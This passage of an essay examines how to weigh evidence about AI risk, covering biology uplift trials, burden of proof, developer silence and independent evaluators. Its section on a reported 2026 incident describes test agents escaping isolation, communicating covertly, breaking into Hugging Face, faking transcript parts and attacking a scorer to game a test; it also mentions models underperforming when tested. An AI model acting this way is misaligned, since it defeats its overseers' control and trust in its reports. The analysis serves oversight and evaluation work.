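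A positive result from the weak test is much more informative than a negative one. At 30% sensitivity, a positive result raises the credence from 20% to 60%, while a negative result lowers it by less than five points. This matters for AI because the most common defects in testing, such as bad prompts or unskilled users, make a test miss capabilities and seldom make a model look more capable than it is.

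Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions are independent. A test with 30% sensitivity would need eight negative results to lower the credence as far as one negative result from a test with 90% sensitivity. But if the testers missed the capability the first time because they didn't know how to prompt the model, they will probably miss it the next seven times too.

One can fairly object that these numbers are invented, since nobody knows that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and evaluators rarely know the sensitivity of their tests. Hahn and Oaksford have defended the Bayesian approach against critics in argumentation theory, and maintain that a general standard for the strength of arguments is desirable and possible. The approach is useful even to people who don't trust the numbers, because it shows that they need to consider how likely a negative result would have been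 if the danger were real. One AI trial allows a fairly good estimate of that likelihood.

### From written plans to laboratory work

The early studies of biological uplift tested what people could write. In 2024, a RAND study had teams plan a biological attack, some with LLMs and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference between their plans. The same year, OpenAI gave 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts who had GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those who didn't, and the students who had it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was significant. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

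Written tests with later models gave a clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with LLMs also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Anna relies on this kind of evidence.

Boris can object that the false-positive rate of such a test, treated as a test for real danger, may be very high. A model could easily improve people's written answers without making them any better in a laboratory. If written scores would go up 70% of the time even for a model that gave no practical help, and 95% of the time for one that did, a positive result would move a credence of 20% to only about 25%. (Those figures are made up as well.)

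Finding out what happens in the lab requires having people do the lab work. According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier studies that did this were short or had at most about ten participants. In their summer 2025 trial of 153 novices, the LLM group could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so those filters didn't limit the help participants could get. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the main analysis counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failures.

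Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly, virus production) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

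None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the LLM group's lead on that task (80% to 63%) was significant. The LLM group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting for their number, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

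The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a late step without passing the early ones. If a few able people were in the LLM group by chance, they could put it ahead at many steps at once. The pooled estimate, which allows for differences in participants' skill, is that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with about an 86% probability that the true effect is positive.

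### What the trial could have missed

Only nine people succeeded on the main measure, four with LLMs and five without. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Active Site also notes that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

When they planned the trial, the researchers expected far more people to complete the core tasks, about 14 in the internet group and 31 in the LLM group. If the completion rates had been as they assumed, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the same figures as for the better test in the example above.

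So few people finished that the trial's actual sensitivity was much lower. Given five completions in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant difference. If LLMs had a real but much smaller effect, the trial probably would not have detected it.

Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that the study had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that LLMs double the odds and an 80% chance that they make no difference. After learning only that the result was not significant, she should lower the 20% to about 14%. If her hypothesis had been that LLMs triple the odds, she should lower it to about 7%.

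The LLM group finished slightly behind, so the actual numbers are a little more informative than the words "not significant". If she accounts for how the nine successes divided between the groups, her credence in a doubling falls to about 9%. But the results for the individual tasks and steps mostly favour the LLM group, and she shouldn't ignore those.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. On the main measure, the 95% interval for the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62. The four successes also suggest that fewer than about 13% of such novices would complete the core tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 models, whatever the rate without them.

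### Two readings of the same result

Boris could say that people had a chance to see large uplift and didn't. In a survey before the results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's co-authors, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk became noticeably closer together after they saw the results. They saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the results may not explain all of the change.

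The same respondents thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They therefore expected the overall risk to rise by less than the uplift measured in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skills.

Anna could reply that the trial was unlikely to reveal what the models could do, because its result also depended on how well beginners used them. Novices used the models poorly in the written study too, where LLMs alone often did better than novices with LLMs. On a well-known set of virology questions, Hindustan Times reported, novices with LLMs scored 28% and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Comparing newer models with older ones may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. A determined attacker could spend months learning what the volunteers hadn't learned from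 four hours of training.

There is some evidence against Anna's explanation. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used LLMs more heavily or uploaded more images did no better at cell culture. Participants with and without LLMs both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM users became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while those who couldn't use LLMs became more convinced that they would have helped. But heavy use isn't the same as skilled use, and people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask questions than people whose cells are fine.

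The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues, who later went through the transcripts, found that the 2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on badly written prompts.

The two findings have different implications for Anna's case. If a model could have given the right answer to a better question, the trial underestimated the model, and the null result is weak. If the model would have been wrong however anyone asked, the trial measured it correctly, and Boris is right that the model wasn't much help. But newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, which limits what we can learn about them from the trial.

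Boris therefore has the better reading of the summer of 2025, as long as he claims only that the models didn't give ordinary beginners a very large advantage, not that they gave none. The result is little help to him in an argument about a new model, because a trial of older models would have come out the same way whether or not developers later made more dangerous ones. But Anna can't assume that they did. The trial showed that models with impressive written scores can have a small or undetectable effect in the laboratory, so she needs a reason to think that the new model's scores mean more than the old ones did.

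### What the newer evidence adds

There doesn't seem to be a published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work, and suggested that the trials could find greater uplift.

The developers' studies from 2026 point to larger effects, but on written work. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with and without Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year. According to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of the company's report, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent. Participants who had Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with an older model. This is evidence that the models are improving at planning, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the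 plans.

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it wrote that models in this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". That is stronger than saying it couldn't rule out uplift, and Anthropic has seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But the statement is a judgment about risk, and Anna would overstate her case if she cited it as a measurement of what novices can do.

Some newer tests of models are closer to practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that real laboratories produce. Good scores would answer one objection to older written tests, that they were too tidy. But no person takes part, so the tasks can't show whether a novice would use the model well.

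### What a more decisive study would need

A trial could settle more of the argument if more of its participants succeeded. If the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, researchers would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. That is nearly six times as many as in the 2025 trial. A longer trial might be better. If half the internet group had enough time to finish, about 150 people in each group would be enough.

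METR says that finding capable staff for a large trial is harder than finding the money. It puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, which is in the same range as a good set of written biology questions, but four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Timing is also a problem, since developers released four leading models while the trial was running. The co-author writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide, and notes that this would only work where a developer could still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It would not help with a model that people had already downloaded and could run themselves.

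To test elicitation separately, researchers could give one group the ordinary four hours of training and a second group either several weeks of training or an assistant who knows how to get the most from the model but knows no biology. If the second group did much better, the ordinary group's poor results would be weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve. If the extra training or help made no difference, Anna would have to give up her main objection. A model that detected the test and underperformed would still distort both groups' results.

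Even a very sensitive trial of novices would leave other dangers untested. In an outside review of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that the company's second biology threshold concerns well-resourced teams that might use a model in place of rare expertise. Experts could gain a great deal from a model that doesn't help beginners, because they can tell when its advice is wrong. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, partly because success is difficult to define for something nobody has done before.

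Anna and Boris should also say in advance what they would count as a meaningful result. METR's author gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift than the 2025 trial found. If Boris would consider an uplift of that size dangerous and Anna would find anything smaller reassuring, a trial big enough to detect it could change at least one of their minds. If Anna would already worry about five points, they should find that out before anyone recruits volunteers, because the trial would have to be several times larger.

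## Who must supply evidence when only one side has it?

Even if Anna and Boris agreed on every detail of a better trial, they would still lack most of the existing evidence about the new model, because its developer has it. This evidence includes test results from training, records of what the model did inside the company, and expert reports that the developer considers too hazardous to publish. Anna says the developer should have to show that the model is safe, while Boris says that anyone who alleges a danger should have to show that it exists. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, but that phrase covers two different duties.

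### Production and persuasion

In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) explain the two duties with the case of a woman who shoots and kills a robber in her house. The defence has a burden of production: it must offer some evidence that she acted in self-defence, such as testimony that he was threatening her with a gun. If it offers none, the claim of self-defence fails. Once it has offered some, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion: it must make the more convincing case that she did not act in self-defence. If the evidence about the gun conflicts and the court can't tell what happened, she goes free.

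The standard of proof determines how convincing a case must be. Private lawsuits usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", roughly that the claim is more likely true than false, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge who is 70% confident in a claim could accept it in a private lawsuit but would have to reject it in a criminal case.

A presumption is a claim that people treat as true until someone gives them good reason not to, as courts do with a defendant's innocence. Walton considered it weaker than an assertion. A speaker can make one without proving it, and the others accept it for the time being unless they can rebut it. In *Dialectics* (1977), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher separated the burden that stays with whoever starts a dispute from the burden of replying, which shifts between the sides as they argue. On his account, Anna would have to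 support her accusation throughout, but once she has cited the written tests, Boris owes her an answer.

Calegari and Sartor turn these ideas into a formal model with two stages. The first stage labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, without considering burdens. The second rejects any undecided argument that carries the burden of persuasion. In one of their examples, a doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she shows that she wasn't negligent. Her defence is that she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence on that is inconclusive. After the first stage, the only accepted argument is that the patient suffered harm. Italian law puts the burden of persuasion on the doctor, so in the second stage her defence is rejected and she is liable.

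The court can hold her liable and still be unsure whether she followed the guidelines. Calegari and Sartor's basic model leaves that question undecided, though they also offer a version in which anyone who accepts a conclusion must accept the steps that lead to it. The basic version seems better for disputes about AI. If a regulator decides that a developer hasn't proved its model safe and must add safeguards, Anna and Boris can both accept the ruling and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

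The model also makes the burden of persuasion quite demanding, because a doubt about any step of an argument defeats it. A prosecutor who relies on one witness fails if the court can't decide whether the witness is reliable. Calegari and Sartor don't apply this to AI testing. But if a developer had to persuade people that its model can't help novices, and cited a negative test, critics would only have to raise a serious doubt about whether the testers had brought out the model's full abilities. They wouldn't need a test of their own.

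Different parties can also bear the burden of proof for different steps. The patient might have to prove liability overall, while the doctor has to prove that she took proper care. Anna might have to show that a certain ability would be dangerous in a novice's hands, while the developer has to show that its test would have found that ability.

### Three places to put the burden

There are good reasons for Boris's rule that the accuser must prove the charge. Anyone can allege a danger with little effort, and a developer that had to disprove every allegation would never release anything. Precautions also do some harm, such as when filters block legitimate biology research.

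But the accuser often can't get the evidence. In July 2026, some AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, in late May. An outsider who claimed in June that OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions would have been right but unable to prove it. If the lack of proof counts in the developer's favour, the developer benefits from testing and publishing less.

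Anna would rather put the burden on whoever says a model is safe. The developer chose to build the model and profits from it, while the people who might be harmed by its misuse had no say. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare the present arrangements to letting drug companies sell their products without regulatory clearance.

Her rule sets no natural limit on what a developer must show to prove a model safe. A developer that shows its model can't help novices misuse biology must still show the same for experts, and then address hacking. A very high standard of proof would make the rule effectively a ban, and a low one would make it a formality. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work against their developers, proposes a more practical version in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in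 which outsiders try to verify or falsify particular safety claims. One claim it has since agreed to examine at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert the company's controls. Evidence could count against that claim, whereas it is hard to say what would refute "the model is safe".

Anna's rule can also put the burden on the wrong person. Boris says the model is safe, but he has seen no more of the developer's tests than she has. It may be fairer to put the burden on whoever holds the data, whatever they have said about it. Only the developer can produce the test results, and it can do so easily.

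The developer may have good reasons to refuse, since the details could help an attacker or a competitor. A more serious objection is that people who must disclose whatever they find have a reason not to look. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) felt this pressure when they studied the Hugging Face incident as outsiders. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, they write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. A duty to disclose therefore needs to come with a duty to test, and preferably someone other than the developer would decide what counts as an adequate test.

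Holding the data is a good reason for the developer to bear the burden of production, but not the burden of persuasion. Once the developer has handed over everything relevant, Anna and Boris can interpret it for themselves. If the evidence is still inconclusive, who should lose depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is unrelated to who held the data.

### Disagreements that disclosure would end

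Suppose Boris takes a job with the developer and sees a test result. He and Anna both started with a 20% credence that the model is dangerous, and they agree that the test has the 90% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate of the earlier example. The model passes. Boris's credence falls to 2.6%, and Anna's stays at 20% because she hasn't heard. They now disagree, though neither has made a mistake, and Boris could end the disagreement by showing Anna the result.

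He may not need to show her the evidence. If he tells her only that his credence is now 2.6%, and she trusts him, she can work out that the model passed and lower her own credence to match.

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about such cases. Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had private evidence, and that both revise their credences by the rules of probability. Suppose also that their credences in some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know the two credences, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Then their credences in that claim must be equal, even if each has evidence that the other has never seen.

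The proof starts with the set of all situations that are possible given Anna and Boris's common knowledge. Anna's possible evidence divides this set into groups, one for each thing she might have seen. Her credence must be the same in every group, say 30%, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. If the claim has a probability of 30% within every group, it has a probability of 30% over the whole set. Boris's possible evidence divides the same set into different groups, and by the same reasoning his credence must equal the claim's probability over the whole set. Since they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so his credence is also 30%.

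People can agree in this way without having learned everything they could from each other. Suppose Anna has seen how one fair coin landed, Boris has seen how another landed, and they want to know whether both landed the same way up. Each has a credence of 50% that they did, and knows that the other does too. This satisfies the theorem, but they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they saw.

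Real disputes seldom meet Aumann's conditions. Anna and Boris probably had different priors before they saw any test results, because she expects written skill to carry over into the laboratory and he doesn't. Common knowledge also requires each to be certain that the other reasons correctly and speaks honestly, and outsiders can't be certain of that about a company with a product to sell. If a spokesman would call the risk low whatever the tests had found, Anna can't infer the results from his statement. But the theorem does give her a reason to ask whether somebody better placed who disagrees with her has seen something she hasn't. If they still disagree after sharing all their evidence, something other than a difference in evidence must explain it.

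### When the developer says nothing

The developer often publishes neither a result nor a credence. Whether its silence is evidence depends on when it tends to stay silent.

Suppose a developer runs the same test on the 1,000 models in the earlier example. As before, 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 40 of the 800 harmless ones fail, and the rest pass. The developer then withholds 50% of the failing results and 10% of the passing ones. The withheld results cover 92 dangerous models (90 that failed and 2 that passed) and 96 harmless ones (20 that failed and 76 that passed), so 92 of the 188 models with no published result, or about 49%, are dangerous. An outsider who knows that the developer tested a model but sees no published result should therefore raise her credence that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 49%.

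She can do this without accusing anyone of dishonesty. A conscientious developer might also withhold more of the alarming results, because they are more likely to contain something an attacker could use. If the rates of withholding are the same, she should reach the same conclusion about the model whatever the developer's motive.

The figure of 49% depends mostly on how much more often the developer withholds bad news than good news:

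| Reassuring results withheld | Alarming results withheld | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 50% | 49% |
| 40% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% |

If the developer always publishes good news, its silence is as alarming as a published failure. If it withholds both kinds of result equally often, its silence is uninformative. Its silence is reassuring if it usually publishes alarming results and doesn't bother to write up the others. Boris can reject the 49% by rejecting the assumed rates, and Anna will struggle to defend them because outsiders can't count unpublished results.

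Silence is weaker evidence of danger when the test is less sensitive. With a sensitivity of 30% instead of 90%, silence would raise the credence only to about 31%, because most dangerous models would pass and the developer would publish most of those passes. The example also assumes that the developer's choice to publish depends only on whether a result is alarming or reassuring. If the developer publishes mild warnings and withholds severe ones, silence is stronger evidence of severe dangers than the calculation suggests.

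The outsider may not know whether the developer ran the test. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, whether the model is dangerous or harmless. Out of 1,000 models, 500 would be untested, including 100 dangerous ones. The developer would be silent about 94 of the tested models, including 46 dangerous ones. Altogether, 146 of the 594 models with no published result would be dangerous, so her credence should rise only to about 25%. If she were 90% sure that the developer had run the test, it should rise to 38%.

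A developer that wants to hide bad results therefore also has a reason to hide its tests. If it had to announce each test before running it, outsiders could learn much more from any results it didn't publish. But they would also have to consider why it ran the test. If a developer tests only the models it already suspects are dangerous, the announcement of a test is itself a reason for concern.

### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face incident

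Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, but it didn't know who. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but hadn't connected them with the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies combined their evidence on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Either company would have found it harder to identify the attacker from its own records alone.

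On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the incident and METR published the one by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR for the investigation. OpenAI could draw on its own logs, training records and staff, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. The outside investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days and saw what OpenAI gave them.

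OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators reported that this set had gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent.

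They also checked for missing records by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't held back a large group of transcripts, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages. Even complete records would not have been fully accurate, because agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

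OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR had proposed a much fuller kind of investigation, which would trace such behaviour back to a model's training and assess the developer's remedies. The Decoder reported that this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that its staff missed warning signs in May, but companies rarely invent that kind of bad news about themselves.

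The accounts agree on most of what they both cover. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and many of them were stuck on tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. The accounts differ mainly on motive. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat by looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

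This may be a difference of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes agents that already had the right answer and kept attacking because they thought the scorer would reject it. Readers can't do much to settle the matter, because OpenAI could redact non-public information from the outside report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could at least tell readers that, apart from the omissions they note, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who trusts them has much less reason to suspect that the missing passages contradict their report.

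### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders had seen some internal evidence before. METR's review of a 2025 risk report relied partly on Anthropic's internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. But METR's staff could not look for evidence inside the company themselves, as Anthropic's employees could.

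The two sides then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over this to protect their trade secrets. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Anthropic said that some of its evidence could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine it and publish their conclusions.

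The team's six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. NDTV adds that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights because it needs approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop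 AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI moved more slowly. While it was still finalising contracts with assessors, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

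Their assignments vary. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls.

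Apollo's terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, deal directly with the problem of silence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI followed this rule perfectly, and unfavourable findings contained no more confidential information than favourable ones, readers could not tell from a redaction whether the removed text was favourable. But unfavourable findings may well contain more, because the details that show a model is risky can also be valuable intellectual property.

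Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then be like someone who knows that the developer ran a test and hasn't published the result. That is better than hearing nothing, but they would still have to guess how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless information.

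Critics say the access is too narrow for evaluators to find the right questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. On the published terms he seems to be right, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk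 to most of their colleagues.

All these arrangements are voluntary, including the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in September, which commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators. A legal duty to undergo audits, of the kind associated with Illinois's SB 315, would at least stop a company from refusing all outside scrutiny. Lawsuits can also force disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Each side in an American civil case can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, so the state may obtain records that no evaluator has seen, though it would still have to persuade the court of what they show.

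## Does evenly balanced evidence leave anything to disagree about?

Suppose the developer publishes everything it has on the new model, and Anna and Boris read all of it and agree that it favours neither of their views. Even if they both settle on a credence of 50%, they can still expect quite different things from the model. Some philosophers also think that people can study the same evidence and reasonably reach opposite conclusions, so Anna and Boris may not both have to settle on 50%.

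### Two people at 50%

The economist John Maynard Keynes noticed that evidence can grow without favouring either side any more than before. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he wrote that probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence may raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. (Lawyers often use "the weight of the evidence" to mean the balance.) Keynes admitted that he was unsure how much this mattered, but he returned to it in his later *General Theory*, where he warned against relying on very uncertain matters when forming expectations. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he distinguished "very uncertain" from "very improbable" there and referred readers to the old chapter.

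Suppose Anna and Boris each think there is a 50% chance that the next novice who uses the model will keep human cells alive in culture. Anna is relying on the equivalent of 2 past attempts, of which one succeeded. Boris is relying on the equivalent of 100, of which 50 succeeded. They then watch three novices, and all three succeed.

In the simplest Bayesian treatment, Anna and Boris each add the new results to the old ones and take the share of successes as their credence that the next attempt will succeed. Anna now has 4 successes out of 5, so she moves to 80%, while Boris has 53 out of 103 and moves to about 51%. Starting from his 100 observations, he would need 150 successes in a row to reach 80%.

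But Anna and Boris already disagreed before the first novice made an attempt. Anna's credence that all three would succeed was 25% (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), while Boris's was about 13% (50/100 × 51/101 × 52/102). Boris was about 96% confident that the long-run success rate lay between 40% and 60%, while Anna was only 20% confident. The new results made their disagreement obvious, but Anna and Boris could have found it earlier by asking each other about more than the next attempt.

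Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, saw a problem for anyone who measures evidence by probability alone. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has a credence of 50% that it will land heads. If she then sees half a million heads in a million tosses, her credence is still 50%, so it doesn't reflect what she has learned. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, answers this "Paradox of Ideal Evidence" with a measure of the weight of evidence. The tosses greatly increased the weight of her evidence without changing its balance.

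In 2005 the philosopher James Joyce refined Keynes's distinction. On his account, the balance of a person's evidence is reflected in how high her credence is, and its weight in how little that credence changes when she learns something new. He also considers how specific the evidence is, or how sharply it separates one possibility from the others. If ten thousand novices were surveyed and we learned only that between 20% and 80% of them had succeeded, our evidence would draw on a lot of data but still be very unspecific.

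### Suspending judgment as keeping a question open

Many philosophers would tell Anna and Boris to suspend judgment, which is different from settling on 50%. Feldman, for example, thinks suspending judgment is the only reasonable option when the evidence is balanced or too complicated to assess. In *Doxastic permissiveness and the promise of truth*, Drake (2017) argues against the underlying principle that someone with equal reason to believe a claim and to believe its opposite should suspend judgment about it. He presents a case in which, he argues, a person has equal reasons but needn't suspend judgment.

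The principle does look doubtful for beliefs that make themselves true. Suppose a singer will hit a high note if she believes she will, and miss it if she believes she won't. Either belief would be true, so suspending judgment would only deprive her of a true belief. But Anna's beliefs about the model won't change how much it helps a novice, so her case isn't an exception of this kind.

A lottery shows how suspending judgment differs from having a credence of 50%. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets should be 99.99% confident that it will lose. Many philosophers still think she should suspend judgment before the draw about whether it will lose, because nothing she knows distinguishes her ticket from the winning one.

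Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, asks why anyone would suspend judgment at all. Poor evidence explains why a person shouldn't believe either answer, but suspending judgment involves more than not believing. Friedman quotes another philosopher's remark that even rocks and numbers lack beliefs. Someone who suspends judgment takes a neutral attitude to the question, and her poor evidence doesn't explain what that attitude is for.

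Friedman argues that suspending judgment is for inquiry, and that a person suspends judgment about a question if, and only if, she is inquiring into it. Part of her case comes from grammar. People suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain or *who* broke the vase, but nobody suspends judgment *that* it will rain, so she takes the attitude to be directed at a question. Inquiry in her sense needn't involve actively looking for evidence, but an inquirer will at least be alert to information that bears on her question. Collecting evidence isn't enough either. A trash collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene as a detective, but only the detective is inquiring, because she wants to know who did it. Friedman traces the idea to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who wrote that some schools thought they had found the truth and others thought nobody could, while the sceptics were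 "still investigating".

If Friedman is right, Clara is still part of the argument after suspending judgment. She wants an answer and would read the next trial with interest. This attitude suits sparse evidence, because one more study could easily change her mind.

Friedman's account fits some other cases less well. *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) objects that a person can be agnostic because her evidence is insufficient and decide not to inquire. For example, someone can suspend judgment about whether Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head, which nobody will ever learn, without having the question on any agenda. Friedman could reply that this person would still take notice if a reliable count turned up. But then "inquiring" means so little that it hardly explains why anyone would bother to suspend judgment. McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment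 a Question-Directed Attitude?*, also rejects Friedman's account of what suspended judgment is directed at. One can accept these objections and still agree with Friedman that suspending judgment involves more than having no opinion.

### Can a believer disagree with someone who suspends judgment?

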